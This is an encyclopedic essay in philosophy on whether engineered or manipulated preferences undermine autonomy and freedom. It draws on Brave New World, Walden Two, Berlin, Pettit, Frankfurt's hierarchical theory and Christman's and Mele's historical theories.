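# Autonomy and the origin of preferences: whether engineered preferences undermine freedom

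## Freedom, autonomy and the origin of preferences

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means governing oneself by acting competently on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers usually distinguish it from freedom of action, which people have when nobody obstructs what they want, or might want, to do. In ordinary life the two tend to go together, but a person can have freedom of action and still seem to lack autonomy when somebody else has deliberately produced their desires. For example, a state or a parent might shape a child so thoroughly that the grown person wants exactly the life that awaits them. Nobody obstructs that person, yet many people feel that something has gone wrong. Philosophers disagree about what it is, and a few doubt that anything has gone wrong.

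### Two invented societies

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* supplies a stock example of engineered preferences. In the novel, hatchery technicians grow human embryos in bottles and prepare each batch for its future work. Embryos meant for mines and steelworks in the tropics travel through alternating hot and cool tunnels. The technicians pair the coolness with hard X-rays, so that the embryos have a horror of cold by the time they leave the bottle. Staff later teach the children to love heat. The hatchery's Director says that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do". Nobody will have to force these workers to stay in the tropics, because they will not want to live anywhere else.

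The psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a friendlier version in *Walden Two* (1948), a novel that EBSCO summarises as depicting a happy community run on Skinner's own principles of control. The community raises its children with carefully arranged rewards, and as adults they do what it needs and feel free doing it. Its founder, Frazier, whom Time called Skinner's alter ego in *Skinner's Utopia* (1971), confesses to having had one idea in his life, the control of human behaviour. Skinner meant the community as a model and thought critics had not looked hard enough at their own notion of freedom. In a later essay, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020) quotes from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Skinner wrote that a person feels free when he does the things he wants to do, and then asked, "But why does he want to do them?" A 1972 essay in Partisan Review rejected Skinner's view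 that a science of behaviour would make the concept of freedom useless, but granted that much social commentary takes people's wants as given without examining where they came from.

Members of these societies get what they want more reliably than anyone else does. Any complaint against the societies must therefore concern the wants themselves, the people who instilled them, or the options that don't need to be closed because the members don't want them.

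### The terms, and a driver who wants a cigarette

Strictly, a preference is a ranking of one option over another, but writers on autonomy use the word more loosely. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, the philosopher John Christman (1991) uses "desire" and "preference" to cover motives, values and any favourable attitude towards a state of affairs, so in this sense the tropical worker's love of heat is a preference. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and his wish that the craving would go away is a second-order desire. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one does.

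A person can have freedom of action without autonomy, and may still be responsible for what they do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Ian Carter describes a driver who turns left at a fork and then right at a crossroads. There are no roadblocks and nobody is forcing the turns, so the driver has freedom of action. But the driver is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, and knows that the right turn probably means missing a train to an important appointment. The driver lacks autonomy with respect to smoking, having failed to control an urge that they would much rather not have. If the driver knew that the craving would come and could easily have bought cigarettes that morning, the people waiting at the appointment may still be right to blame the driver.

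Suppose the same driver quit smoking years ago and, after due thought, sets off for the appointment, but misses the train because the police have closed the road. The preference for getting to the appointment is as much the driver's own as anyone's preferences are, but the driver isn't free to act on it. Nobody would blame the driver for missing the train.

### What autonomy requires

Theories of autonomy usually include two conditions, which Christman sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). The competence condition requires the abilities for self-government, such as rational thought and self-control, along with freedom from serious pathology and systematic self-deception. The authenticity condition specifies what makes a desire or value the person's own.

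Huxley's hatchery undermines both competence and authenticity. For the lowest caste, the Epsilons, technicians starve the embryo of oxygen by slowing the pump that feeds it, which stunts the brain first. An Epsilon fails the competence condition, and that treatment is recognizably wrong without any theory of where desires ought to come from. The hatchery also conditions the Alphas, the top caste, but leaves their intelligence intact. An Alpha who is clever, self-controlled and devoted to the post that the planners chose seems to have most of the abilities that any account of competence would list. If this Alpha still falls short of autonomy, the failure presumably lies in authenticity, so the Alpha is a better test than the Epsilon of whether the origins of preferences matter.

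Autonomy can be a property of a single desire or of a whole person. Addicted smokers, for example, are autonomous people in general, but some cannot control their smoking. The difference matters for engineered preferences because the amount of engineering varies so much. An adult secretly given a taste for a brand of coffee still has a lifetime of other tastes and convictions to weigh it against, whereas the workers in Huxley's Brave New World have hardly any that the hatchery did not supply. Checking whether a person's desires fit together into a coherent life does not settle whether the whole person is autonomous because, as Christman points out, thorough enough conditioning would also make them fit. Someone brainwashed to want whatever the brainwashers say can build a coherent life around those desires.

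Autonomy can be held to a basic or an ideal standard. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Ideal autonomy means being as authentic as possible and free of manipulative or self-distorting influences, and perhaps nobody has ever reached it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, a plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults who are free of debilitating pathology and oppressive conditions, because so much else depends on it. On many views, basic autonomy is the basis for equal political standing and legal responsibility, and it protects people from having others run their lives for their own good.

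Any requirement about the origins of preferences faces two problems. First, nobody picks their parents or their first language, and as Christman puts it, "no person is self-made". If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a preference, no one would have even basic autonomy, so a theory must explain which outside causes undermine autonomy. Second, adults may overrule young children because young children lack autonomy, so denying basic autonomy to the conditioned Alpha goes some way towards licensing others to ignore what the Alpha says.

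### The contented slave

Defining freedom as the absence of obstacles to what one wants has an old problem, because it implies that a person can become freer just by wanting less. Suppose a slave wants to leave the estate, keep some wages, marry someone on the next farm and sing on Sundays, but the owner permits only the singing. Then the slave stops caring about the other three, either from resignation or because the owner has used a drug that removes those desires. No desire now meets an obstacle, so by this definition the slave has gone from mostly unfree to perfectly free, even though the owner's restrictions have not changed.

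Most modern discussion of this problem begins with Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, control over one's own life. Some defenders of positive liberty accept that a contented slave is free. They hold that people can become free by ridding themselves of desires the world will not satisfy, as Stoics and Buddhist sages have tried to do. Berlin compared this to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. Carter's entry on liberty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives liberals two more reasons to resist this view. People often talk themselves out of wanting things because others have denied them those things, and someone else can remove a desire by brainwashing, which hardly anyone would describe as setting a person free.

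Berlin's own account of negative liberty initially had the same problem. In 1958 Berlin described this liberty as the area within which people can do what they want, which would count the drugged slave as free. Berlin corrected this in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), arguing that if freedom rose with the satisfaction of desire, a ruler could liberate people by conditioning them out of every desire the ruler did not intend to satisfy. On the corrected view, freedom depends on which doors are open, how many and how wide, whether or not the person wants to go through them. Later theorists of negative liberty have mostly agreed that people are free to the extent that others do not prevent them from doing whatever they *might* want to do, so the slave behind shut gates is unfree, however contented.

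This seems the right verdict on the slave, but it helps less with Huxley's workers. If the World State kept no guards and sold cheap tickets north to anyone who asked, the workers would still stay where they are, because they love the heat. Judged by the options open to them, they would be about as free as anybody. Some liberals accept this conclusion because they think respect for persons means taking people's choices at face value, without an official inquiry into how each person came to make them.

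One could try to count the conditioning as an obstacle. Theorists disagree about whether a phobia constrains freedom. If it does, the horror of cold that the hatchery instils with X-rays is an obstacle to life in the north, and one that other people put there. The love of heat is harder to treat this way because it blocks nothing. Christman makes the general point about hypnosis and subliminal messages. Even if internal restraints reduce freedom, these techniques make a person prefer to do something rather than stopping them from doing something. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom has the same form, in which an agent is free *from* a constraint *to* do or become something. A want produced by hypnosis has no obvious place in this formula as a constraint.

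A theorist of negative liberty could reply that hypnosis too strong to resist removes the option of refusing, and can be counted as a restriction for that reason. But much influence is weaker. A technique that makes the mine look delightful but leaves the worker quite able to turn it down removes no options. If the technique is objectionable, the reason must be something other than the number of options the worker has.

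Positive liberty seems relevant here because it concerns who is in control. In a 1962 television interview, which appears on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin described it as the idea that the source of authority must lie in me. The conditioned worker is a difficult case for this idea because the worker's days follow the worker's own desires, but the Director put those desires there.

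Berlin thought that ideals of freedom turn into excuses for tyranny when people appeal to a truer self that wants something other than what conditioning has taught a person to want. They divide the person into a higher, rational self and a lower self full of unreflecting desires. They then observe that some people are more rational than others, and conclude that the more rational may coerce the rest and call it liberation. Berlin had the Soviet Union in mind. His warning applies with some force to engineered preferences, because anyone who wants to rescue Huxley's workers must claim that what the workers say they want is not what counts. Even if that claim is right, the rescuer may have no good evidence of what the workers would have wanted without the conditioning.

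### Freedom from a master's power

Philip Pettit, the leading defender of republican freedom, would start the diagnosis from the power that one party holds over another. He argues that a person is unfree when dominated, meaning subject to power that its holder is not forced to use in line with the interests the person avows. A slave whose kindly owner never interferes is still dominated. Conversely, interference need not make people unfree if proper institutions keep it in line with their avowed interests. Pettit also draws on Berlin's point that people cannot make themselves free by adapting their desires to what the powerful allow. If they cannot, Pettit argues, it is hard to see how they could make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful to avoid interference.

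A person can be dominated without wanting anything that the powerful party might refuse. Carter's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a husband who could, without any check, prevent his wife from leaving the house. She is terminally ill and deeply depressed and has no wish to go out, and everyone knows it. She is still dominated. Huxley's workers are also dominated, however content they are, as long as the Directors can do what they like with them.

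Many theorists of negative liberty doubt that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. They say unchecked power is bad because it makes interference more likely, and that a measure of people's options can include that likelihood. Republicans answer that likelihood is irrelevant and that people are free only if no one can interfere with them with impunity. Critics find this too demanding, since a large enough group could always unite against anyone.

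Whichever side is right about that, engineered wants raise two further difficulties. The first is that if the Directors instil the workers' avowed interests and then scrupulously serve them, their day-to-day rule looks properly constrained. Pettit can answer that the earlier power to instil those interests was itself unchecked, which seems correct, but then his theory needs to account for power over the formation of preferences as well as power over choices. The second is that engineered preferences can outlast the domination that produced them. Suppose the hatchery burns down, the Directors die, and the workers go on living under decent laws with no master. They still love the heat and the mines, for the same reasons as before, so anyone who thinks something is still wrong must be thinking about the preferences rather than anybody's power.

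### Rival answers

What, then, makes a preference a person's own? Philosophers have given several answers.

- On endorsement theories, of which Harry Frankfurt's is the best known, a desire is one's own if one identifies with it on reflection, wherever it came from.
- On historical theories, including Christman's and Alfred Mele's, it also matters how the person came to have the desire, and some processes rule it out.
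- Bernard Berofsky and others equate autonomy with competences such as the ability to respond to reasons, so that a preference's origin matters only if it has damaged those abilities.
- Defenders of substantive theories, such as Marina Oshana and Paul Benson, reject content-neutral accounts, on which a preference for anything at all can be autonomous, and hold that a person under certain kinds of constraint by others is not autonomous even if they chose that position freely.
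- Some philosophers who think free will is incompatible with determinism, among them Robert Kane, whom the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites, require the agent to be the source of the action in a way that a complete set of earlier causes would exclude, whether or not anyone arranged those causes.
- Skinner's answer was that every preference comes from genes and environment, and that the useful question is which kinds of control produce good lives.

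## Endorsing one's own desires

According to an endorsement theory, Huxley's Alpha is as autonomous as anyone else if he endorses the devotion to his post that the hatchery gave him. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out his version of the theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper about what separates persons from other creatures with desires.

### Three addicts

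Many animals want things, and some seem to deliberate about how to get them. Frankfurt thought that only humans also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving arrives.

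Frankfurt therefore concentrates on what he calls second-order volitions. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to lead her to act. The desire that does lead her to act is her will. Suppose someone at a desk wants to work and also wants to go out. If she wants the desire to work to prevail, she has a second-order volition, and if that desire keeps her at the desk, she has the will she wants. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be clever about satisfying its desires, but it doesn't care which of them it acts on.

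The paper's main examples are three men with the same physical addiction and a craving that none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates the craving and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. Because he has taken sides, he can meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own, even though the craving occurs in his own mind. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to restore the craving if it began to fade.

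Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted his desire for it to prevail. But he still takes the drug freely, and may be responsible for taking it, even though he cannot do otherwise. The craving moves him because he is addicted, and also because he wants it to, so he has made this will his own. An Alpha whom the hatchery has left unable to want any other post would be in the same position.

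Frankfurt (2005) went further in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, a pair of Stanford lectures. He held that a person's will is free when the desire behind an action agrees with the person's higher-order volition about which desire that should be. By this test the willing addict seems to have a free will after all. In 1971 Frankfurt had said that people feel a lack of freedom if they realise that their will matches their volitions only by happy chance. By 2005 he accepted that the match could come from blind chance, or from causes that have nothing to do with our wishes, and he thought that a person who has it is as free as we can conceive of being.

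### The argument for ignoring origins

Frankfurt didn't set out his reasoning as a numbered proof, but the paper and the lectures together suggest something like this:

1. Every desire comes in the end from causes outside the person's control. Nobody designs a life from scratch.
2. People nevertheless sometimes act on desires that are their own.
3. So an outside cause does not by itself stop a desire from being a person's own.
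4. In the clear cases of a desire that isn't a person's own, such as the unwilling addict's craving, the person rejects it.
5. When someone acts on a desire, wants to act on it and has no conflicting desire at any higher level, nothing is defeating or coercing that person.
6. So a desire is a person's own if the person now stands behind it, whatever caused it.

The first three steps establish only that *some* outside causes are harmless, and a hypnotist's suggestion may not be one of them. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 5. A critic can say that something did defeat the Alpha years ago, and that the lack of any struggle now shows how completely it succeeded.

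As part of his defence, Frankfurt argues against Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that they helped to cause them. Frankfurt replies that producing a trait is not what makes it one's own. A man who took up smoking of his own accord and now struggles conscientiously against it is still responsible for having started, but when the craving makes him smoke, it moves him against his will. A woman who has been kind since infancy, and is glad of it, did nothing to make herself kind, yet few people would call her kindness foreign to her. Frankfurt thinks what counts is our present effort to manage ourselves and "not the story of how we came to be" where we are. The two examples are good evidence that making one's own desires is neither necessary nor sufficient for owning them. They are weaker evidence about the hatchery, because nobody planned the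 woman's temperament.

Frankfurt also doubted that a freedom that depends on special origins would be worth having. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had argued that a free agent starts a new chain of causes without being caused to do so. Frankfurt asked why anyone should care about this, since a man who moved his hand in Chisholm's miraculous way would notice no difference from moving it in the ordinary way. But people care about things they can't detect from the inside, such as whether a friend's affection is genuine. Someone who learned that a company had installed their religious faith might care a good deal, even if the faith felt the same as before.

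### What makes the second-order desire one's own?

If a craving is not the addict's own until he endorses it, the endorsement presumably has to be his own as well. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same problem again. Gary Watson raised this objection in *Free Agency* (1975). Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without making any of them more truly the person's own than the others. Someone could even be a wanton about their second-order desires, having several and not caring which prevails.

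Frankfurt had anticipated the problem. In 1971 he answered that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, and that this commitment holds at every higher order, leaving no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, because the person seems only to be refusing to go any higher. He also argued that if commitment is what makes a desire one's own, people might as well commit themselves directly to courses of action, which would make the hierarchy of desires superfluous.

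Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded the idea of a decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt's essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* compares making such a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times can stop without being arbitrary once there is no reason to expect a different total. Likewise, a commitment is wholehearted when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. The person may be mistaken, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt replies that all deliberation carries that risk. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare question whether identifying with an answer requires so much confidence, since a person might settle on a total while suspecting that another check could change it.

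The comparison has another weakness, which matters more for engineered preferences. Getting the same total repeatedly is evidence that it is correct because the correct total doesn't depend on what the person adding thinks. A commitment has no obvious equivalent to check it against. If the hatchery has shaped how an Alpha reflects as well as what he wants, he can reflect ten times and get the same answer each time because of that shaping.

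Wholeheartedness may also be too much to ask of ordinary people. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is unavoidable in many decisions, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. It would be odd if such a person were less self-governing than an Alpha, whom the hatchery made wholehearted before he could speak.

In his later work, Frankfurt argued that the series of endorsements ends in love, which for him included devotion to ideals as well as to people. We can't start or stop loving at will, and on his account we don't need reasons to love. Children seem valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and the love doesn't usually come from noticing the children's value. As Whittingham explains in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, love gives a person reasons to act and limits what they can will, so acting in line with it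 counts as governing oneself.

This may be a fair description of parents, but it makes self-government rest on attachments that a person didn't choose and can't give up at will. Frankfurt allows that people can sometimes arrange conditions that make love more likely. Someone who learned to do this reliably could create the attachments on which another person's autonomy rests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general difficulty the *ab initio* problem: if a person's autonomy ultimately comes from something they can't reflectively endorse, it seems to start from something over which they aren't autonomous.

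### Watson's appeal to values

Watson's solution was to replace higher-order desires with values. To value something is to judge it good or worthwhile, and a person can want something without judging it good at all. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value that her other concerns outweigh. Frankfurt came to a similar view in his lectures, with the example of a father who suddenly wants to kill his beloved son. The desire gives the father a problem to deal with, but not even a weak reason to act on it.

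Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, which produces judgments about what to do all things considered, from their motivational system, which consists of whatever moves them to act. An action is unfree when the motivational system produces it against the person's values. Those values are the principles and ends that the person would put forward, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as defining a good and defensible life. Higher-order volitions play a smaller role in his account, because people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. If they conclude that an action is worth doing, they naturally want the desire to do it to prevail.

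Watson's appeal to values ends the regress of higher-order desires better than decisive commitment does. A person can reject one value only on the basis of others, so they would have no basis for rejecting all of them at once. A person's judgment that something is good also seems to represent them better than another urge would. But Watson's account doesn't restrict how people came by their values.

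Watson discusses upbringing through the example of a person who was taught by habituation to avoid divorce in all cases, and who still feels the aversion while seeing no justification for staying married. He treats that aversion as a leftover of acculturation, not as one of the person's values. But if the upbringing had also led the person to calmly defend the view that divorce is wrong, the aversion would be one of their values by Watson's definition. The Alpha's tastes would pass the same test if Huxley's technicians conditioned his judgments along with them.

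### Two meanings of "identify"

It is also unclear what it means to identify with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy distinguishes acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself from approving of it. Acknowledgment is too weak, because the unwilling addict can admit that the craving is part of him. Approval looks too strong, because a man may disapprove of his own impatience even though it is characteristic of him and other people rightly hold him responsible for it.

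Some of the difficulty comes from treating two issues as one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates the control people need over an attitude to be responsible for it from what makes the attitude fully theirs, in the sense of being part of who they are. The impatient man can be responsible for snapping at a waiter even if impatience isn't part of what he stands for.

Frankfurt's later lectures suggest another solution, since they require only that people consent to having a desire and to its influence on them, whether with welcoming approval or "in weary resignation". The impatient man meets this condition if he has accepted his temper. But so does the slave who, out of resignation, stopped caring about leaving the estate, so the desires he has left would be as much his own as anybody's.

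### The obedient wife

Hierarchical theories also assume that the higher-level attitude represents what the person really wants. In a 1986 paper, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman questioned this with the case of a wife raised to be obedient. The wife might defend obedience as her considered principle yet keep feeling angry and frustrated, and part of her might want to refuse. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, the wish to refuse is external to her, like the unwilling addict's craving, and she has the will she wants each time she suppresses it. Watson's theory seems to give the same answer, because obedience is what she values.

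It is at least as plausible that the resistance is more her own than the principle is, because her upbringing supplied the principle and her anger may be the one thing it failed to shape. Friedman thought that putting a "true self" at the top of the hierarchy begged the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that second-order judgments are often rationalisation or self-deception, and that oppression can taint them as much as it does everyday choices.

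Frankfurt could reply that the wife is not wholehearted, so on his mature view her obedience was never a good example of freedom. That seems fair, but it leaves open which side of the conflict is hers. She could also become as wholehearted as Frankfurt requires by getting rid of her anger, perhaps with a pill her husband bought.

However, first-order feelings can also be less authentic than a person's principles. A man who grew up among bigots may come to think that bigotry is wrong but still flinch when a black family sits down beside him. He reached the principle himself, whereas the flinch came from his upbringing. The level of an attitude therefore seems to be poor evidence of whether it is the person's own.

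### Autonomy as integration

On Friedman's alternative, the integration model, desires and principles of different orders have to fit together, and none has automatic authority over the others. The wife's obedience falls short of autonomy because so much of her is at odds with it. Laura Ekstrom's account, which Whittingham also describes, is similar. Ekstrom identifies the self with the beliefs a person accepts and the person's preferences, meaning higher-order desires formed in trying to work out what is good. An action is autonomous if it comes from a preference that coheres with the rest of these attitudes. The regress is less of a threat here because a preference gets its standing from the attitudes around it and doesn't need another preference above it.

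But an integration requirement can't rule out a preference that conflicts with none of the person's other desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain. If she is happy to live this way and has no conflicting desires, her deference is as well integrated as any preference could be. Feminist philosophers disagree about whether women like her lack autonomy. On a theory that considers only coherence, they are autonomous, and so is someone whose equally coherent deference was produced by a hypnotist.

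John Christman objects that thorough conditioning would also make a person's desires fit together. This objection is especially awkward for these accounts because they imply that more thorough engineering can make a person more autonomous. If the hatchery mistakenly left a worker with an occasional longing for snow, his love of the heat would be imperfectly integrated and he would fall short of full autonomy. If the technicians then removed the longing, he would become more autonomous.

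Some philosophers accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes strict coherentists, including Frankfurt and Watson, as holding that neither the origin nor the content of higher-order attitudes matters to autonomy. The attitudes needn't be rational or well informed either. This view is consistent, and it gives outsiders no excuse to overrule the Deferential Wife by claiming that her preferences aren't really hers. But there can be other reasons to leave her alone, including doubt about whether the outsiders know any better.

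### When someone else supplies the endorsement

Implanted values pose the clearest problem for Frankfurt's account. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a passion for selling insurance and an unreserved second-order volition to act on it. She has everything the account requires, yet most people would hesitate to say that she governs herself.

Frankfurt's reply was that the cause makes no difference to how freely she acts. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he considers a willing addict whom someone else has deliberately turned into an addict. He says that both people may be *fully* responsible for the drug-taking, although neither is *solely* responsible. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Frankfurt doesn't say who caused the addict's delight in the addiction, but he later held that the causes of people's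 identifications are irrelevant too.

The two switches explain why a manipulator's guilt need not excuse the person manipulated, since responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between people. But neither person in that example made the other flick a switch, whereas the hypnotist uses the woman's will to get the insurance sold. Anyone who thinks manipulation undermines freedom will regard this difference as crucial, and the example gives them no reason to change their mind. Defenders of the hard-line reply to manipulation arguments accept that such a woman acts freely.

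Gerald Dworkin developed a different endorsement theory in the 1970s, at about the same time as Frankfurt. He required authenticity, meaning that people identify with their motives, and what he called procedural independence, meaning that this identification was not itself produced by hypnosis, manipulation, subliminal influence or the like. The woman selling insurance identifies with her passion, but she lacks procedural independence.

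By *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin no longer thought that identification was crucial. He defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. This is an improvement in some ways, because a person torn between two desires can be autonomous if she is able to consider the conflict and try to do something about it. The obedient wife may have this capacity even if she has never applied it to the principle of obedience. It is harder to say whether the Alpha has it. He can think about his devotion to his post as cleverly as anyone, but if the hatchery has ensured that he will always approve of it, he may have no real ability to change it.

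Dworkin kept procedural independence as a further requirement, so he still had to say which influences violate it. A good teacher may do more than any hypnotist to determine how a child will later reflect, and nobody wants to count all education as interference.

We can't tell whether a person is autonomous by looking only at what she now wants and endorses. Two women could have the same passion for selling insurance and approve of it just as wholeheartedly, even if one developed the passion and approval over ten years in the trade and the other acquired them in ten minutes with a hypnotist. If only the first is autonomous, the difference must lie in how they came to have the passion and the approval, and Frankfurt was wrong to think that origins don't matter.

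## How a desire was acquired

John Christman and the American philosopher Alfred Mele have developed two of the best-known historical theories of autonomy, partly by criticising each other.

### Chuck and Sweet Sally

Mele argues that history matters by comparing two killers from his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019). De Marco and Cyr quote both stories in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to get rid of his reservations and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man named Don.

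Until last night, Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth, and her character made her incapable of wanting to seriously harm anyone. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased the values that prevented such desires and implanted Chuck's. They left her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had always found merely unpleasant. She thinks about this desire and judges, correctly, that it fits her values. She sees no good reason not to kill George if she can get away with it, and that afternoon she kills him.

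The argument from the two stories runs roughly as follows:

1. Chuck is morally responsible for killing Don.
2. Sally is not morally responsible for killing George.
3. When they kill, Chuck and Sally have the same relevant values, stand behind them equally and are about equally able to deliberate and respond to reasons.
4. So whether someone is responsible for an action can depend on how they came to have the values behind it.

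Its target is internalism, the view that responsibility depends only on a person's internal condition. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defines this condition as everything true of a person's psychology at a given time, excluding how it came about. Frankfurt is an internalist and rejects step 2. In 2002 he added only that the desire must be fairly well integrated with the rest of the person's psychology. Sally's desire is well integrated because the psychologists removed everything that would have conflicted with it.

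Many people find it hard to accept that Sally is as guilty as Chuck, and several philosophers have tried to explain this away. Michael McKenna suggests that she is just as responsible for the killing, but that Chuck is also to blame for having become a killer. John Martin Fischer thinks that people are really noticing Sally's lack of autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. If Fischer is right, the story is poor evidence about blame but good evidence that the origin of a desire matters to autonomy.

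Others reject step 3 and look for a difference between the two killers as they are now. David Shoemaker proposes that mind-controlled people can't critically examine the motives implanted in them. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a controller needn't damage anyone's ability to reflect. The controller need only put the new values at the centre of the victim's identity, so that she usually judges everything else by them rather than the reverse. Sally reflects perfectly well on whether to kill George, but she uses the values Chuck gave her.

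People may not judge most carefully when a case involves a murder. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* adapts an earlier pair of Mele's cases that doesn't include one. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years, and she believes such long days would destroy what is good in her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values and remove all the competing ones. Beth is soon staying into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal. Few people will care much whether she is responsible for the review, but it is hard to believe she is governing her own life, even if she now enjoys it as much as Ann enjoys hers.

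Perhaps the trouble in these stories is the manipulators, not how Sally and Beth got their values. Philosophers have tested this by leaving the manipulator out. In one case, Natalie is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values in much the same way. She, too, kills her neighbour. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so anyone who excuses her as readily as Sally must have some other reason for doing so.

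Gideon Yaffe thinks it matters whether a manipulator or blind causes shaped a person (discussed in De Marco and Cyr 2024, *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*). On his view, a manipulator who wants a certain result will put a straying victim back on course, whereas blind causes would let the victim stray, so the manipulated person has fewer possible lives. This seems true of a prisoner whose jailer spends years making him docile. It is less clearly true of Sally, who would seem no freer if the psychologists had died as soon as they finished manipulating her.

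Natalie's case is also a problem for historical theories, because ordinary people sometimes change almost as much as she does. Some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and hardly anyone concludes that they no longer run their own lives. A historical theory has to explain how these changes differ from the one the storm caused in Natalie.

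### Christman's conditions of 1991

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman proposed three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes them in full. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
- This lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection, and would not have done so.
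- The person's reflection on the process is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The standard of rationality is low. The person's beliefs must not obviously contradict one another, and their preferences must be transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Christman didn't require objectively good reasons for the desire, because autonomy would then no longer depend on what real people judge and decide.

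A man might love cooking because he spent much of his childhood in his grandmother's kitchen. He never chose to love it and has never wondered why he does. If he had watched this happen, he would have seen himself enjoying his grandmother's company and praise, and slowly coming to enjoy the work itself. He would probably have let it continue. Nothing was impairing his judgment, and he can approve of the process without contradicting or deceiving himself. He is therefore autonomous with respect to cooking, although he got the taste for it from other people and luck.

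The woman to whom a hypnotist gave a passion for selling insurance was in a trance and could not attend to what was happening. If she was previously a contented botanist, she would presumably have resisted had she been able to watch, so she fails the first condition. A cleverer hypnotist might begin by making her welcome every suggestion, so that she would have watched the process without objecting. But then the hypnosis itself would explain why she didn't object, and she would fail the second condition. This condition also at least partly answers the regress objection to Frankfurt, because her acceptance of the process doesn't need a higher acceptance to support it, as long as nothing was interfering with her reflection.

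Christman's conditions do not rule out any particular method of changing desires. If the botanist had lost her job, taken a post in insurance and paid the hypnotist to make it bearable, she would not have resisted, and she might be fully autonomous in her new passion. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices to come about that way. This seems right about smokers who pay for hypnosis to help them quit. Christman's view also helps distinguish conversions from storms, since many converts would not have resisted what was happening to them, whereas the sweet Natalie would have been appalled.

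### Alice's addiction

Mele objected that a desire can have an impeccable history and still enslave the person who has it. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain phenomena directly, and she succeeds. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and rationally judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't.

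Alice accepted the development of her desire with a clear head, so she seems to meet all three of Christman's conditions. Yet she is hardly governing herself when she is controlled by a desire she wants to be rid of. Mele also noticed that Christman required people to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. Christman told him in a letter that the requirement should cover present rationality too, which Mele welcomed as a step in a promising direction. But this change wouldn't rule out Alice's case, because she is rational when she concludes that she should stop.

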